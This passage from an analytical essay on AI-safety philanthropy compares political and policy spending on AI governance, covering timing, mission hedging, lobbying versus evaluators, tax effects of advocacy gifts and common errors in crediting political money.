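| All reach, in the fast world only | 3.49 | 0.87 |

The last row changes the answer most, and the example implicitly assumes that reach is the same in both worlds. Fast progress could lower reach because officials decide sooner, hold more meetings in secret and hear from richer opponents. It could also raise reach if frightened officials look for outside help. A donor with a week to improve the estimate should spend most of it studying how reach differs between the two worlds.

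Of the individual channels, reach into statutes affects the threshold most, even though fast progress is supposed to make statutes less important. Higher reach there makes slow-world money more valuable, which raises the threshold. The defense row barely affects the threshold, but only because its reach in the example is so low. A donor who already funds cleared experts might have ten times that reach, which would lower the threshold to 1.3.

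The slow-world share for statutes may also be too high. Congress made only one of the 12 US federal decisions about frontier AI counted earlier, and several of the 12 came before the recent acceleration. If the statute share is 30 percent in the slow world and the other channels' shares are scaled up to match, the threshold is again 1.3.

### Giving before or after the trigger

The model so far assumes that money arrives in time to affect a decision. The Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic came about a day after the Treasury secretary heard of the flaw, and agencies had less time to design the classified tests than it takes to get a top-secret clearance. A donor who waited for either event could not have bought much influence. The alternative is to fund standing capacity, meaning staff, equipment and relationships, before anyone knows what the decision will be.

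Donors also take a long time to give away large sums. The Counterfactual, a newsletter that calls for safety donors to spend billions on politics, estimates that AI safety has 30 to 60 grantmakers. At Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder, three investigators on the technical safety team gave out $140 million in a year, or about $47 million each. If a billion dollars suddenly became available, someone would have to evaluate the grants before any advocate could spend the money.

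Much of the expected money isn't available yet. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard 2026) reports that Anthropic's seven founders have promised 80 percent of their equity, worth $112 billion at the offering price, but that many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. The founders' pledge is voluntary and revocable (Canelakes 2026, *'Voluntary, revocable'*), and its size depends on the share price. If even a small part goes to AI policy, the best opportunities will be less short of money in 2028 than they are now. This is a reason for donors who can give this winter to do so.

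### What this means for mission hedging

The same example can show when a hedge does more good than ordinary savings. Suppose the fast and slow worlds are equally likely, but the stakes are three times as high in the fast one. A dollar that arrives in time then does 3 × 0.0087 ÷ 0.0152, or 1.72, times as much good in the fast world as in the slow one. Suppose also that money saved until after a trigger is half as effective in the fast world. As in the earlier example, ordinary savings of 100 stay at 100, while a hedge grows to 160 under fast progress and shrinks to 40 under slow.

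| Choice | Good done, slow | Good done, fast | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spend 100 now on standing capacity | 100 | 172 | 136 |
| Save in an ordinary portfolio | 100 | 86 | 93 |
| Save in a hedge | 40 | 137 | 89 |

If late money worked as well as early money, the hedge would be the best choice, with an average of 157. It beats ordinary savings if late money is at least 58 percent as effective as early money, and beats spending now if late money is at least 84 percent as effective.

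Standing capacity loses value when people leave or contacts lose their jobs. Here it needs to keep about 68 percent of its value to do better than ordinary savings. A laboratory's equipment and methods seem more likely to hold that much value than a lobbyist's friendship with one White House adviser.

How much of its effect political money loses by arriving late depends on the channel. It loses almost all of it in an 18-day dispute over an export letter, but much less in the annual defense bill or the 2028 presidential primaries, where the dates are known in advance. A sensible approach is to pay now for evaluators and staff, who have to be ready for quick decisions, and save the rest for scheduled ones.

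The hedging literature mostly leaves out this problem of timing. Roth Tran showed when a donor should hedge but not by how much, so *A preliminary model of mission-correlated investing* adapts the standard portfolio-choice model to estimate the amount. *Philanthropists probably shouldn't mission-hedge AI progress* shows how much the answer depends on what a dollar is assumed to do. One version of its model treats research as drawing ideas from an urn. When progress is fast, there are fewer draws left and less chance that someone else would have found the same idea, so each draw is worth more and hedging can make sense. In another version, wealth compounds until advanced AI arrives, and no plausible inputs favored hedging. Neither version closely matches political spending, because a missed decision may not come up again.

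Finding a good hedge is also hard. In the data behind that essay, an index of semiconductor companies tracked AI progress only about as well as the S&P 500 did. A bank could sell a contract that pays out when AI advances, but it would probably charge too much.

Many safety donors are already hedged because their wealth is in AI companies. An Anthropic employee has to decide how much to sell. Selling some shares as soon as the rules allow, to pay for standing capacity, gives up part of a hedge that the donor may never have chosen. The worry that AI shares would crash in the worst scenarios is another reason to sell. *Does EA's funding base have the wrong correlation structure?* considers the reply that a crash would more likely mean AI had turned out to matter less than people expected, and rejects it, citing technical evidence. The rise in Anthropic's stock during a year of alarming incidents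 slightly supports the reply, but one company's first weeks of trading are weak evidence.

### Comparing the forms of spending

The ratings below are judgments based on the record since 2023, for a donor with no special access to officials.

| Form | Statute | Executive order | Export control | Defense and classified | Diplomacy | Time to be useful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lobbying | Good | Little | Little | Little | Little | Months to years |
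| Election spending | Some, mostly in primaries | Little before 2029 | Little, through Congress | Little, through Congress | Little | Until the next election |
| Staff placements | Good | Some | Some | Some | Some | One to two years |
| Outside evaluators | Some | Some | Good | Some | Some | A year to build, then days |
| Litigation | Some, after passage | Some, after signing | Little | Little | None | Months to years |
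| Track-two work | None | None | None | Little | Good, if the dialogue already exists | Years |

Evaluators have no zeros and few weak entries because officials can use a test result wherever they make the decision. For example, a measurement of how dangerous a jailbreak is could inform a Senate bill, an export letter or a talk with Chinese scientists. This makes evaluators valuable to a donor who can't predict which channel officials will use. Lobbying scores highest on statutes, so it is the better choice for anyone who expects slow progress or thinks Congress will act in 2027.

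Litigation is hard to rate because it depends on having a client who can sue. Anthropic won one of its two cases against the Pentagon's designations, but an advocacy group usually can't show the harm needed to sue. A donor can keep lawyers ready at modest cost and wait for a company or customer who can.

*Philanthropy's Urgent Opportunity to Create the Interim International AI Institution* proposes something broader than track-two work. Foundations would immediately fund an international AI body, which would start work while governments were still discussing what they want. This would avoid years of negotiation, but governments would have no duty to listen to the body, so its influence would depend on whether officials found its work useful.

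### The argument over funding advocacy

Advocates complain that safety funders neglect politics. They make the case most fully in *An Activist View of AI Governance*, a seven-part series from 2025 by an advocate at the Center for AI Policy, a small group that lobbied Congress for strict safety laws and closed that year for lack of money. The author estimates that AI governance has three researchers for every advocate and thinks the ratio should be reversed. The fourth post, "Shift Resources to Advocacy Now," concedes that a new field needs some abstract research but says most of it is done. Another post lists "orphaned" policies, good ideas that nobody has turned into legislative text. The last two blame the funders, who in the author's view employ too many academics and judge grants too informally.

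The author had an interest in the outcome, since the first post was partly a fundraiser, but critics have mostly answered the argument on its merits. Some fear that clumsy advocacy will turn safety into a partisan cause. They point to Biden's 2023 order, which advocates had supported and many Republicans then opposed because it was Biden's. Others expect developers to adopt good safety techniques without a law, as long as the techniques cost little. Hesitant funders also worry about locking in bad rules, or about weak groups using up the time officials will give the subject.

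Both sides were arguing mainly about Congress. If the executive makes most of the decisive choices, a large force of congressional lobbyists can influence less, which weakens the case for simply reversing the ratio. That wouldn't support the critics' preference for research either, because a paper that no official reads doesn't influence decisions in any channel. The dispute over Anthropic's models depended on a technical question that few outsiders could answer. People who could run the test and knew whom to call would have been useful, and neither side's categories fit them well.

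*Stop donating to AI safety research* (2026) renews the case with figures. The AI industry spent over $100 million on federal lobbying in 2025, while the lobbying group it calls the largest on the safety side spent $310,000. It wants individuals to give to social welfare groups, even though such gifts aren't tax-deductible. Its example is a donor with an income of $5 million who gives $1 million to a charity:

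1. The first 0.5 percent of income, $25,000, is not deductible.
2. The remaining $975,000 saves 35 percent in federal tax, or $341,250.
3. The gift therefore costs the donor $658,750.

A gift of $658,750 to a lobbying group costs the donor as much as the larger, tax-deductible gift to the charity. The lobbying group therefore has to do about 1.52 times as much good per dollar to be the better choice. The tax difference disappears for small gifts. For example, someone who earns $3 million and gives $15,000 gets no deduction whether the money goes to the charity or the lobbying group.

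The gap in lobbying totals is weaker evidence than it looks, because companies also lobby on copyright, electricity and contracts, and a large gap doesn't show what the next dollar would achieve. A commenter on the essay says that a group's legal form matters less than the work it does, since charities that do advocacy are short of money too. Outsiders also can't easily tell which lobbying groups are effective or most need the money, a problem for donors raised in the discussion of *AI policy 501(c)(4) recommendations for individual donors*.

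*Stop donating to AI safety research* cites an estimate by Zach Stein-Perlman, who advises political donors, that gifts to politicians and PACs do roughly five times as much good as gifts to the best lobbying groups. The essay's author hasn't checked the estimate. In the worked example, multiplying reach into statutes by five and changing nothing else would raise the fast-world total from 0.0087 to 0.0207. It would also raise the threshold to 3.1, because a donor who is that good at influencing Congress does best when Congress makes the decisions.

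Direct gifts have stricter limits than super PAC money but go to the campaign itself. Transformer's *AI safety's 'hard money' may be its secret weapon in the midterms* noted how many Anthropic employees were making them. A reader replied that the employees' gifts came to $880,000, against $25 million from super PACs, and would need to be some 20 times as efficient to have equal influence, though the two figures give a ratio of 28. That comparison is the right test of who has more influence overall, but an individual donor needs to know only how much influence the next gift adds.

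Political giving can also close off other ways to have influence. *Consider donating to Alex Bores, author of the RAISE Act* recommended a gift of $7,000, the legal maximum, but warned readers that political gifts are public and could hurt their chances of a federal job. For a machine-learning engineer who might otherwise join a government testing team, that harm could easily outweigh the benefit of the gift. *Coming around to political donations*, written by a donor whose earlier candidate had lost, recommends checking early whether voters like a candidate, for instance by looking for previous local office. Bores met that standard as a sitting state legislator, but he also lost.

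The Counterfactual makes the most ambitious proposal, which is to spend billions on films, advertising, polling and campaigns so that people who already favor AI rules care enough to vote on them. In the Yale Youth Poll of spring 2026, voters ranked AI near the bottom of 30 issues, at 24 percent, compared with 84 percent for the cost of living. A documentary on AI risk earned only $713,480 in American cinemas. The newsletter blames poor distribution, but it may be that few people wanted to see the film. A mass campaign could reach a president who cares about public opinion, but it would be too slow for most decisions in the fast-world column.

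Funders have started to respond to the criticism. In July 2026 Coefficient Giving hired Caleb Watney, the co-founder of a policy think tank, as its first managing director of public policy (Coefficient Giving, *Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney*, 2026). His responsibilities include US AI policy and government relations, but the appointment alone doesn't show how much funding will follow.

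### Common errors

Donors often credit political spending for decisions that officials already wanted to make. The Counterfactual notes that Nvidia raised its lobbying spending sevenfold in 2025, to $4.97 million, and that the administration then weakened chip controls and Congress dropped the GAIN AI Act. But the White House also opposed that bill. Donors can make the same mistake about elections. In the first twelve competitive races called in November, crypto and AI super PACs had put $74.7 million behind the losing side and $28.3 million behind the winning side, by White's count. Crediting the money for the wins would mean blaming it for the losses too, and the national swing explains both better.

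Double counting is common when several groups work on one bill. Suppose a coalition raises the chance of a testing clause by four percentage points, but the group that drafted it, the group that lobbied for it and the PAC that helped elect its sponsor each claim three. Their donors then believe they added nine points in total. A better measure of each group's effect is how far the chance would have fallen without it. The indirect effect of Congress can also be counted twice, if a donor adds it to the executive rows and includes it in the direct reach as well.

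Estimates often ignore that opponents can respond to spending. A simple formula for contests sets a side's chance of winning at *a*/(*a* + *b*), where *a* is its own spending and *b* its opponent's. A side with $10 million against $30 million has a 25 percent chance. Another $10 million raises that to 40 percent, but only to 33 percent if the opponent also adds $10 million. The formula exaggerates the power of money because it leaves out everything else, but it illustrates danieleth's point about declining returns. The same $10 million would raise the richer side's chance by only five points, from 75 to 80 percent.

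A meeting doesn't guarantee agreement, so the reach of a gift that buys one is roughly the increase in the chance of a meeting multiplied by the chance that the meeting changes the decision. In Kalla and Broockman's experiment, describing supporters as donors raised the chance of meeting a chief of staff or member of Congress by about ten percentage points, but it didn't make legislators more likely to sign on to the bill. If one in twenty of these meetings changed a vote, which is an invented and probably generous figure, the reach would be half a percentage point.
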